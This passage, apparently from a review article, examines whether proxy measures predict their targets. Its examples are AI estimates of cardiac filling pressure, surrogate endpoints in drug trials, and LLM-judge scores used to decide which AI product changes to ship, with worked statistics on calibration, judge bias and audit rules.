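| AUC for the label | 0.87 to 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Share of high wedge pressures detected | 80% | 77% |
| Share of lower wedge pressures correctly cleared | Not reported | 79% |

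The older model looks slightly better on both figures the studies share, but its AUC measures agreement with E/e′ rather than with wedge pressure itself. Its 80% detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, since a model that flagged everyone would detect 100%. Nakamura's team tested an unchanged model on another hospital's patients and reported both rates, which is much stronger evidence that the model tracks wedge pressure.

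E/e′ is a particularly doubtful label for a model meant to monitor patients over time. Sharifov and Gupta (2017), in *What Is the Evidence That the Tissue Doppler Index E/e′*, collected studies that measured E/e′ and filling pressure before and after the pressure was changed by an intervention such as exercise, a drug or an infusion. Nine of the studies covered people with a normal ejection fraction. In seven of these, with 429 participants in total, E/e′ was not useful for assessing changes in pressure. The two favourable studies had 12 and 10 participants. In the largest exercise study, LVEDP rose significantly when 181 patients raised their legs, but E/e′ stayed the same, so a model that reproduced E/e′ perfectly would also have missed the change.

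A label can also make a test nearly circular. Jiang and colleagues trained models to predict a grade of heart function calculated from ultrasound measurements under a guideline, and gave the models the same kind of measurements as inputs. The AUC was 0.99, but a model can achieve that by relearning the guideline's rule. Murray and colleagues list AUCs from 0.76 to 0.88 for tests against catheter measurements, which are a more independent reference. The lower scores are not surprising, though the studies differ too much in their patients and cut-offs for a direct comparison.

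### From an electrocardiogram to ventricular volume

One model has been compared with nearly every link in the chain. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for left ventricular diastolic function and filling pressure*, Lee, Ito and colleagues (2024) trained it on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from 98,736 patients at the Mayo Clinic. They labelled filling pressure as high if at least three of four ultrasound measurements were abnormal: e′, E/e′, the size of the left atrium, and the speed of any blood leaking back through the tricuspid valve on the right side of the heart. In a test on another 98,763 patients, the AUC was 0.911.

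O’Sullivan, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG for Diastolic Dysfunction in Congenital Heart Disease*, then applied the model to adults born with heart defects, many of whom had also had a catheterisation. Its AUC for a wedge pressure of 20 mmHg or more was 0.74. They also calculated how closely its estimate of filling pressure followed other measurements:

| Measurement | Rank correlation with the model's estimate |
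|---|---|
| Right atrial pressure | 0.43 |
| Peak right ventricular pressure | 0.43 |
| Wedge pressure | 0.33 |
| LVEDP | 0.09 |
| LVEDV, adjusted for body size | −0.08 |

The estimate tracked right-sided heart pressures more closely than the left-sided pressures it was meant to reflect. O'Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to the training label. The speed of the tricuspid leak reflects pressure in the right ventricle, and right-sided disease is much more common in these patients than in the training data. In patients with left-sided defects, the estimate's correlation with wedge pressure was about 0.56.

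Some tests were up to a year apart, which would weaken all of these correlations. The delay probably does not explain why the correlation with LVEDP was so much weaker than the correlation with wedge pressure, since both are measured by catheterisation, although the two sets of patients were not identical. The patients' unusual anatomy also makes this a hard test, and the correlations may be higher in ordinary hearts. Lee's team did not design the model to estimate volume, but a clinician who used its output to judge preload in these patients would have learned almost nothing about how full the ventricle was.

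The model's output did predict survival. After adjustment for age, other diseases and a blood marker of heart strain, patients in the worst of its four grades had a 63% higher death rate than those in the best. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the model may also detect disease outside the heart, such as cirrhosis and kidney disease. That would make it useful for finding patients at risk without making it a better measure of filling pressure.

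### An ultrasound tool tested against catheter readings

The label also matters for a commercial tool that detects heart failure with preserved ejection fraction from a short ultrasound video. In this disease, the ventricle ejects a normal share of its blood but fills only at high pressure. The tool's developers used labels that experts had assigned from symptoms, blood tests and imaging. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* reports that, compared with diagnoses of that kind, the tool detected 87.8% of patients with the disease and correctly ruled it out in 81.9% of those without it.

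Sachar, Latz and colleagues (2026), in *Invasive haemodynamic validation of an artificial intelligence echocardiographic tool*, compared the tool's results with catheter readings in 47 patients in Chicago, after excluding four whose scans were indeterminate. Doctors had measured wedge pressure both at rest and during exercise in 28 of the patients, and 20 of these met the catheter criteria for the disease (at least 15 mmHg at rest or 25 mmHg during exercise). The tool detected the disease in 6 of the 20 (30%) and correctly ruled it out in 7 of the other 8 (88%). Because the sample is small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anything from about 15% to 52%, but even the top of that range is far below 87.8%.

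This is probably partly because the tool analyses a scan taken at rest. Across the whole group, the median resting wedge pressure was 20 mmHg in patients the tool flagged and 15 mmHg in those it cleared, but the median during exercise was 30 mmHg in both. The Chicago patients were also harder to diagnose than most, since their doctors had referred them for suspected disease or unexplained breathlessness. For at least 14 of the 47, the scan and the catheterisation were a year or more apart.

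The paper's abstract overstates the tool's performance. It says that among 25 patients with an inconclusive clinical risk score, the tool correctly identified 80% of those with confirmed disease. The 80% is actually the share of the tool's positive results that were correct (4 of 5). The tool detected only 4 of the 18 patients who had the disease, or 22%.

### Patients left out of the test

A model's test score is an average over the patients tested, so it may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy in patients whom the researchers excluded. Murray and colleagues found that nearly all of the ultrasound studies excluded people with atrial fibrillation, serious mitral valve disease, pacemaker rhythms or poor images. For patients with atrial fibrillation or mitral valve disease, it is therefore uncertain whether the model estimates wedge pressure accurately, and wedge pressure itself can misestimate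 LVEDP.

SEISMIC-HF 1 excluded people who were unstable, on a ventilator or dependent on a mechanical pump, so the patient in shock after a heart attack could not have entered the study. The patch's limits of agreement therefore do not apply to that patient, for whom its error could be larger or smaller.

Researchers sometimes exclude patients without intending to. Lee's team applied no exclusion criteria when gathering patients, but they could not label the 20% whose four ultrasound measurements split evenly between normal and abnormal. The main test omitted these 55,248 people, so its AUC of 0.911 applies only to patients whose ultrasound results were fairly clear. When the team ran the model on the omitted patients, a prediction of high pressure was associated with a 34% higher death rate, compared with 70% in the main test group, which suggests that the output was still informative for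 them but less so.

Leaving out difficult cases can raise a model's score without changing the model. In a study by Gruca and colleagues, reviewed by Murray and colleagues, a model used the motion of the left atrium to classify whether LVEDP was at least 15 mmHg, and was right for 153 of 194 patients (79%). Excluding the 37 patients with the most borderline scores raised accuracy to 87%, so the model had been right about only 16 or 17 of those 37, no better than chance. Leaving such patients unclassified may be sensible, as long as the researchers report how many there were and clinicians have another way to assess them. An AI company will raise an LLM judge's score in the same way if it tests the judge only on support conversations where its human graders agree.

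### Accurate predictions and treatment effects

If a model can predict a patient's outcome from a cheap recording, researchers might use it to test treatments without waiting for the outcome. They would record each patient before and after treatment and compare the two predictions. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, argue that high predictive accuracy is not enough for this. The treatment's effect on the outcome must also show up in the recording, in a form the model has learned to interpret.

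They demonstrate this with a simulation in which a patient's outcome depends equally on two hidden variables, and the treatment changes only the first. One model received a precise measurement of the second variable and a noisy one of the first, while the other received the reverse. Both explained about 51% of the variation in outcomes among untreated patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would rate them equally. The simulation's equations imply a true treatment effect of about 0.66. The model with the noisy measurement of the first variable underestimated this effect by 0.53, or four fifths, while the other model was off by 0.01.

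Dean and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real patients. They trained a model to predict heart failure from ECGs, excluding everyone who had received anthracyclines or trastuzumab, two cancer treatments known to raise the risk. They then applied it to ECGs taken before and after treatment from 644 breast cancer patients given anthracyclines and 195 given trastuzumab. The changes in predicted risk were closer to conventional estimates of the treatments' effects for anthracyclines than for trastuzumab. The two treatments are thought to harm the heart in different ways, and the ECG may show one kind of harm better than the other. The conventional estimates may also be wrong, because they came from comparing patients whose doctors had chosen different treatments.

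A patch that predicts wedge pressure could fail in a similar way. If patients with slower heart rates in the training data tended to have lower wedge pressures, and a new drug slowed the heart without changing the pressure, the patch might show a drop in pressure that a catheter measurement would not.

The risk is lower when AI only automates a reading that researchers already accept as an endpoint. Dean and colleagues give the example of a liver biopsy scoring tool that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for use in trials. For less direct predictions, they propose collecting the true outcome for some of the treated patients and using it to correct the model's average error. In the simulation, correcting with true outcomes for 5% of the patients removed nearly all the bias from the worse model. The corrected estimate also had a confidence interval about 30% narrower than an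 estimate based on those outcomes alone.

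## Statistical theory: when a change in a proxy predicts a change in the target

The two models in Dean and colleagues' simulation predicted outcomes equally well, but one missed most of the treatment's effect. Statisticians had encountered this problem in drug trials decades earlier and developed a theory of when an effect on a surrogate predicts an effect on the target. Schultzberg's rule for releasing changes to AI products is based on that theory.

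### Correlation across patients

Patients with kidney failure often have too few red blood cells, and the drug Epogen makes the body produce more. In a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming described a trial that compared the standard dose with one high enough to bring patients' haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, up to normal. The high dose raised haematocrit by almost 10 points, but the death rate rose by 30%. Researchers could have expected the death rate to fall by at least a quarter, because within the dose groups each 10 points of extra haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death.

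Sicker patients probably already had lower haematocrit, which would produce the correlation even if haematocrit had no effect on survival. Fleming attributed the extra deaths to an effect of the drug other than raising haematocrit, probably blood clots. He concluded from such cases that a measure isn't a valid surrogate for an outcome just because it correlates with it.

A support agent's scores could mislead a company in the same way. A customer with a simple problem is likely to get a reply that the judge scores highly, and is unlikely to write again. High scores would then correlate with solved problems across conversations, even if rewriting the replies to raise their scores didn't help customers.

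A treatment can also help patients without changing the surrogate. Fleming described a trial of gamma-interferon in children whose weak immune systems left them open to serious infections. The researchers had considered judging the drug by how well the children's blood killed bacteria, which would have spared half of them three placebo injections a week. They ran a longer trial instead. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no effect on bacterial killing.

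### The Prentice criterion and the surrogate paradox

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate deserves the name only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this requires that the surrogate has some bearing on the outcome, and that a patient's treatment adds nothing to what the surrogate already tells about the patient's risk:

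P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose researchers compare two new drugs with an old one, using controlled blood pressure as the surrogate for survival. The figures are invented.

| | Patients with controlled pressure | Deaths among them | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Drug A | 70% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
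| Drug B | 70% | 15% | 25% | 18% |

Drug A meets the criterion. It lowers deaths only by controlling blood pressure in more patients, so once we know whether a patient's pressure is controlled, knowing the drug doesn't help predict whether they will die. Drug B controls pressure just as well, but its toxicity adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. On every drug, patients with controlled pressure die less often, and drug B controls pressure in more patients than the old drug does, yet more patients die on drug B. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

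*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) describes real drugs somewhat like drug B, which doctors gave after heart attacks to suppress irregular heartbeats. The drugs did suppress them, and hundreds of thousands of patients a year took them before a placebo-controlled trial showed that they tripled the death rate.

The paradox can occur without a toxic side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can occur when the treatment raises the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average. For example, a drug might be given to two equally common types of patient. In the first type, the drug raises the surrogate by 2 units, and each unit shortens life by a month. In the second, each unit would lengthen life by 3 months, but the drug doesn't change the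 surrogate. On average, the drug raises the surrogate by 1 unit and each unit adds a month of life, but the drug shortens life by an average of one month.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, credited to Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox:

- Within each treatment group, patients with a higher surrogate are more likely to do well.
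- The treatment shifts the surrogate upwards across its whole range.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

Researchers can check the shift in the surrogate with a short trial. The last condition, which drug B breaks, concerns all the treatment's effects that the surrogate doesn't capture. Checking it requires data on the true outcome under that treatment, but researchers use a surrogate to avoid waiting for those data.

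Statisticians have looked for weaker conditions that they can test. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several results, including limits on the share of people who could be harmed even though their surrogate improves. It is hard to go much further because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. As Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, even an infinite number of randomised trials would therefore not reveal how closely individual effects on a surrogate follow individual effects on the outcome. Trials can estimate average effects, which are a more modest goal.

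### Surrogacy across trials

Researchers who have many finished trials can plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's average effect on the surrogate along one axis and its average effect on the outcome along the other. Suppose four drugs raised a surrogate by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and prolonged life by 2, 4, 6 and 8 months. A fifth drug that raises the surrogate by 3 units should then add about 6 months. If the four drugs had instead changed survival by +2, −2, −2 and +2 months, the plot would not help predict the fifth drug's effect. Researchers usually summarize the plot with R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that a straight line through the points accounts for. R² is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

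*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a correlation across trials can differ from a correlation across patients. When women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, the tissue removed sometimes contains no remaining tumour, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a drug's effect on the complete response rate barely predicted its effect on relapse and death, with a trial-level R² of 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). Critics objected that there were only 12 trials and that they compared very different treatments. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact R², but the correlation across patients still does not show whether a drug that raises the complete response rate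 also reduces relapse and death.

Besides side effects and shared causes, Buyse and colleagues describe how even a perfect surrogate can lose its predictive value when doctors act on it. If doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, more patients will get it after a drug with a low response rate, and survival may end up the same as with a better drug. *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* therefore warns that the survival gap it found in patients treated between 2012 and 2021 may not persist now that doctors tailor later treatment to the response. A company would create the same problem if it had a second model rewrite every low-scoring reply before sending it. A worse version of the agent would have more of its replies rewritten, and customers might notice no difference.

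Some surrogates pass, such as disease-free survival in early HER2-positive breast cancer. In eight drug trials with 21,480 patients, effects on disease-free survival predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85, after the analysts left out one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die, so the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. But Fleming told the Institute of Medicine forum that surrogates "tend to work best where you need them the least", and relapse is already a large step towards death from cancer.

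### Four claims about an AI score

AI developers who call a score "valid" may mean any of four things, which Schultzberg separates by what each one compares.

| Claim | Unit compared | Usual evidence | Question for the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | One reply | Agreement between judge and people | Would a person have passed this reply? |
| Cross-system | One model | Benchmark ranking against people's preferences | Is this the best of several models? |
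| Unit-level | One user in an experiment | Score and outcome for the same user | Does the version affect this customer only through the score? |
| Trial-level | One change to the product | Effects of many past changes on score and outcome | Will this new prompt solve more problems? |

Unit-level validity is the Prentice criterion. It is hard to check for most AI products because the score comes from a fixed set of test tickets and the outcome comes from live customers, so nobody has both for the same person. Trial-level validity doesn't require both for the same person, because it compares each change's average effect on the score with its average effect on the outcome.

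Schultzberg proves that neither implies the other. Suppose every new version of an agent raises customers' scores by 1 or 2 points and changes their outcomes by +1 or −1, with a separate coin toss deciding each amount. Within each experiment, the version affects customers only through the score, so the Prentice criterion holds. But the link between score and outcome is positive for some versions and negative for others. A 2-point gain is as likely to come with harm as a 1-point gain, so a company that relies on the score has a 50% chance of being wrong about whether a version helps or harms customers.

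In the opposite case, each version raises the outcome by as much as it raises the score, but individual scores also contain random noise. The average gain in score then predicts the average gain in outcome perfectly. The Prentice criterion still fails in every experiment, because two customers with the same score have different expected outcomes if only one of them got the new version. A company therefore doesn't need to know whether the Prentice criterion holds to decide on releases.

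### A rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

Companies usually measure a change's effect on customers with an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or new version. Schultzberg works out when a company could skip the test. The company records the measured effects of past changes on score and outcome, estimates how these effects are related, and calculates the chance that a new change with a given gain in score fails to help. If that chance is below a chosen limit, the company ships the change without an A/B test. If the chance that the change helps is below the limit, the company drops it. Otherwise, the company runs the test.

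In the worked example, changes to a support agent raise its score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true R² between the two effects is 0.6, and the score gain of a new change has a standard error of 1 point. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the best prediction for a change with an observed score gain of *x* is:

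predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. With a limit of 10%, the company ships if the observed gain is at least 2.94 points and cancels if the observed loss is at least 3.02 points.

| Observed change in score | Predicted effect on problems solved | Chance that it does not help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
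| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Kill |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | Test |
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |

With an R² of 0.6, which would be respectable in a cancer trial, a company using the rule would ship only 14% of changes and reject 6% without an A/B test, so the other 80% would still need one. With an R² of 0.9, it could decide 43% of changes without a test, and with 0.3, only about 3%. For most companies, a good score can reduce the number of A/B tests but not replace them.

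These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship. Schultzberg fitted rules to simulated logs of 100 changes, with a limit of 5% on the share of shipped changes that were bad. On average, about 3% were bad, but one log in five produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With logs of 400 changes, which few teams have, about one in 17 did.

### Noise in the log

The effects in the log are estimates, and their errors make the relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement adds 1, so only 4/5 of the variance in the log is real. True effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and an A/B test with a standard error of 0.3 points adds another 0.09, so only half is real. The observed R² is the true one multiplied by both shares:

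0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that relied on the uncorrected R² of 0.24 might discard a useful score. Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects the estimate. In the log, the variances are 5 and 0.18 and the squared covariance is 0.216, so R² is 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24. After subtraction, the variances are 4 and 0.09, and R² is 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

The subtraction works only if the errors in score and outcome are unrelated. If a company has its judge score the same live conversations that supply the outcomes, an unusually easy batch of customers raises both the score and the outcome. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 made it look like 0.98.

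A log can also mislead because it omits versions that were never tested. Many companies run an A/B test only on versions that already scored well, as Nubank did with its card-delivery agent, so the score gains in the log cover a narrow range. This can inflate the estimated R² to 1, even though a narrow range is usually expected to weaken a correlation. The estimate subtracts the full measurement error from a variance that screening has made artificially small. The result can be negative, and the standard fix for a negative variance then gives an R² of 1. Schultzberg gives a correction, which requires knowing the company's screening rule.

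### A judge that is harder on the new version

Random errors shrink with more test tickets, but a judge's bias does not. Suppose an old version of the agent truly solves 63% of the test tickets and a new one 65%, a gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies (its sensitivity) and 5% of bad ones. Because the new version writes in a different style, the judge passes only 87% of its good replies.

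| | Truly good | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 0.90 × 63 = 56.70 | 0.05 × 37 = 1.85 | 58.55% |
| New version, same sensitivity | 65% | 0.90 × 65 = 58.50 | 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 | 60.25% |
| New version, 3 points less sensitive | 65% | 0.87 × 65 = 56.55 | 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 | 58.30% |

With equal sensitivity, the true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. The judge shrinks every gain by the same 15%, which leaves both the direction of the effects and their R² unchanged. With the lower sensitivity, the gain appears as a loss of 0.25 points. The general formula is:

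apparent gain = *λ* × true gain + *η*ₑ × *p* − *η*ₚ × (1 − *p*)

Here *λ* is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity on the old version, minus 1 (0.85 in the example), and *p* is the share of the new version's replies that are truly good. The terms *η*ₑ and *η*ₚ are the differences between the versions in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, respectively. The example gives 0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25. Testing on more tickets would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

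Judges that favour their own model's writing could cause such a difference whenever a company switches to another model. The difference can also make a real loss in the new version look like a gain. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 could be anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2. People would have to label replies from both versions to narrow that range.

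Raising the pressure in a ventilator raises the wedge pressure without filling the heart, so the treatment changes the error in the measurement used to assess it. Clinicians know the direction of that error in advance, whereas AI evaluators usually do not know the direction of the errors in their proxy scores.

### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the rule on records from the media site Upworthy, which showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Schultzberg started with 4,873 of the archive's 32,487 experiments, then removed those from a period when the randomisation had failed and those with too few readers. This left 183 experiments, and the analysis used one headline change from each.

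An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly the headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Schultzberg used this mismatch between clarity and clicks to separate a score's precision from its ability to predict. The measurements were precise enough that the observed R² should have been about 68% of the true R², but even after correction for noise, R² was only 0.023.

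The relationship was so weak that the rule would have required a gain of 134 points to ship a headline, on a scale that ends at 100. It therefore sent all 183 changes to an A/B test instead of shipping any of them. That is the right response to an irrelevant score, and a company that checked only the judge's consistency would not have noticed that the score was irrelevant. But the result doesn't show that LLM judges in general fail to predict outcomes, since this one was judging something else. It also doesn't show that the rule works when a score is relevant, because the rule made no shipping decision on real data that anyone could check against the outcome.

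A simpler way to test a judge is to count how often it picks the winner of past A/B tests, but this can be badly misleading because companies build new versions they expect to win and published collections favour the successes. According to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a judge that simply prefers the changed web page is right in about 75 to 85% of such tests, though it contributes nothing to the decision. The paper reports a six-week programme that tested judges against real outcomes, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Most results were negative, and the one promising setting gave an inconclusive result on fresh data.

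### Pooling unlike changes

A company with a short log may be tempted to lengthen it by combining every change it has made. Suppose half of the changes are edits to the prompt, which lower both score and outcome by 3 points on average, and half are switches to a better model, which raise both by 3. Within each half, score and outcome vary independently with a variance of 1, so the R² is 0. In the combined log, the gap between the two groups adds 9 to the covariance and to each variance:

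R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The score distinguishes model switches from prompt edits, which the company could already tell apart, but it doesn't distinguish good prompt edits from bad ones.

In a less extreme simulation, Schultzberg combined a class of changes with an R² of 0.72 and another with an R² of 0.02. The combined log had an R² of 0.27, which describes neither class. Under the rule fitted to that log, 10.6% of the shipped changes from the weaker class failed to help, exceeding the 5% limit the rule was supposed to guarantee. A rule fitted to that class alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to a test. The most extreme version of this mistake is validating a benchmark on models of very different ability and then using it to choose between small product changes.

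Nubank's results suggest that the change in outcome that accompanies a given change in score varies. Gupta and colleagues describe a second agent, which helps customers repay overdue loans. Its failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, far less than for the best versions of the card-delivery agent, but customer satisfaction rose by 40 points, slightly more than for those versions. This difference is unsurprising because the two agents had different judges and starting points, but a rule fitted to one agent would have been useless for predicting the other's gain in satisfaction.

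Drug researchers face the same restriction. DeMets and colleagues say that a surrogate is valid only for the drugs or drug classes in which researchers have tested it. Tumour shrinkage, for instance, may relate to survival differently under chemotherapy than under checkpoint inhibitors, which act through the immune system. But dividing the evidence into classes leaves less of it in each. When Schultzberg sorted the Upworthy headlines into ten classes, each had between 9 and 27 changes, too few to establish a relationship or rule one out. A company must therefore choose between a large log of unlike changes and a small log of similar ones.

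### Random audits after deployment

Once a company ships changes based on their scores alone, it stops measuring how those changes affect customers. In the worked example, the company continues to A/B test only changes that move the score by between about −3.0 and +2.9 points, so its log will not show whether larger score gains stop helping customers.

Schultzberg simulated such a break. From the seventh period on, raising the true effect on the score beyond 2 points made outcomes worse, as might happen when developers learn to please the judge. About 19 of every 150 changes still shipped under the rule, but 31% of those no longer helped, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%. A monitor based on the remaining A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7% of the simulations.

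The proposed remedy is to audit a random share of the changes that the rule would ship. The company releases them but keeps some customers on the old version for comparison, so the audit uses some traffic but doesn't delay the release. Random selection matters because a team choosing its own audits might pick changes it doubted or was proud of. When 40% of shipped changes were audited, the monitor detected the break in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after the break began. Harmful changes shipped after the break fell from 59 to 23 per simulation.

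An audit rate of 40% gives up much of the saving, and lower rates would take longer to reveal a problem. Nubank avoids the issue, at greater expense, by first giving each promising version to a small share of customers. Similarly, Buyse and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response in breast cancer for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

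### Whether the next change resembles the past ones

The rule depends on the next change coming from the same population as the changes in the log. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper and tests what happens when several others fail, but doesn't test this one. Suppose the company in the worked example tries a new kind of change whose effects on customers have the usual average and spread but no relation to the score. A simple calculation shows that about 43% of these changes shipped under the rule would fail to help, while the company expected at most 10%.

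One of the paper's simulations comes close to this. A fifth of the changes, both in the log and afterwards, came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome. The estimated R² was nearly correct for the mixture (0.34 against 0.33), but 26% of shipped changes failed to help. Although later changes resembled those in the log, the company could not see that the log contained two kinds of change.

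Medicine has a longer record of later treatments departing from the pattern seen in earlier ones. In advanced colorectal cancer, effects on the time before the disease progressed predicted effects on survival with an R² of 0.98 across 10 early trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may weaken such links. Fleming told the Institute of Medicine forum that effects on blood lipids had come to look like a good guide to heart disease because the link held across diverse treatments. Then torcetrapib improved lipid readings by a new mechanism but raised the number of deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

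A proxy can keep predicting its target when conditions change. *Surrogacy of intermediate endpoints for overall survival in randomized controlled trials* compared trials in soft tissue sarcoma published before and after 2012, when new drugs arrived. The R² between effects on progression and effects on survival was 0.46 in the earlier trials and 0.59 in the later ones. With only 21 usable trials, the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a sharp fall. In an encouraging case from AI, Nubank moved its agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The new model at first failed to look up customer data unless told to. After a small change to the prompt, the judges preferred the GPT-5 version on every criterion except brevity, and Gupta and colleagues report that it also did better with customers.

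A company can test the assumption on its own history by fitting the rule to older changes and checking its predictions for newer ones. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) did something similar for breast cancer trials, using the time until a second progression of the disease. Across 15 trials, the R² was 0.51. When the researchers paired the surrogate as first reported with survival from later follow-up, which is closer to the data a regulator would have, the R² was 0.31 in nine trials and the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Passing such a check would still cover only the kinds of change the company has already made. Prentice made the same point about drugs in 1989, warning that blood pressure might serve to compare drugs that lower it but would be unlikely to serve for drugs that lower cholesterol. When a company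 makes a new kind of change, such as letting its support agent issue refunds, it has no past data on such changes and needs an A/B test.

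## Experiments that calibrate AI judges and check them in new contexts

A company with no past data on a kind of change can still have people check some of the new version's replies, then use the judge's scores to estimate what people would have thought of the rest. *CJE* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes software that does this with a method called Causal Judge Evaluation. The method relies on reference labels, which can be human ratings, expert reviews or observed outcomes. These labels are more trusted than the judge's scores but cost more.

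### From judge scores to reference labels

For the support agent, the method would work as follows:

1. Every version of the agent answers the same tickets, and a single judge scores all the replies against the same criteria.
2. People label a random sample of the replies, typically 5 to 25%.
3. The company fits a calibration, a function that converts a judge's score into the label it expects people to give.
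4. The company applies the calibration to all of a version's replies and averages the results. This estimates the version's level, meaning its average label.
5. For each new version, people label a small random sample of replies, and the company tests whether the calibration is still right on average.

The basic calibration is an isotonic regression. It finds the function *f* that comes closest to the labels (*Y*) without ever falling as the judge's score (*S*) rises:

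minimise Σ(*Y* − *f*(*S*))², where *f* never decreases

Suppose that people rated equal numbers of the old version's replies at each of four scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge's score | Average human label | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The labels are lower at a score of 80 than at 70, so the regression gives both scores the average of their labels, 0.65. The overall average stays at about 0.64. The company can also include other features of a reply (*X*), such as its length. If the judge overrates long replies, a long reply with a score of 80 will then get a lower calibrated value than a short one with the same score.

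### The residual test

A calibration fitted to one version may be wrong for another, and the judge's scores alone can't reveal this. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* using two hypothetical tasks that look identical until someone labels the answers. A quarter of the answers are correct in one task and three quarters in the other. A method without labels must predict the same accuracy for both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

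Causal Judge Evaluation therefore uses labels from the new version. The residual of a reply is its label minus its calibrated value, and the calibration gives the right level for the new version if the residuals average zero:

E[*Y* − *f*(*S*, *X*)] = 0

Here E means the average over all the replies the new version would give. This condition is weaker than the Prentice criterion because it concerns only the average, so individual residuals can be large as long as they cancel out.

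To continue the illustration, suppose people label 100 random replies from a new version.

| Judge's score | Replies | Calibrated value | Average human label | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 70 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 90 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.12 |
| All | 100 | 0.725 | 0.645 | −0.08 |

If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, their average has a standard error of 0.25 / √100 = 0.025. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to −0.03. The interval excludes zero, so the calibration fails the test. It overrates the new version by about 0.08.

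The company could subtract 0.08 from its estimate, but this would correct only the average error. Fitting a new calibration to the new version's labels would also correct for how the error varies across scores. If there are too few labels for that, the company can estimate the level from the human labels alone. It may still be able to use the judge's scores to rank the versions if the gap between them is much larger than the error.

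Bedside checks of a catheter's trace mainly test the instrument. The residual test measures the target in a sample from the new context, so it can detect an error with an unforeseen cause. To do the same before using wedge pressure in a new group of patients, cardiologists would have to measure ventricular volume in a random sample of them. The average error would be of limited use to a clinician treating one patient, but more useful to a company choosing between versions, which mainly needs averages.

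### Five systems and 4,961 prompts

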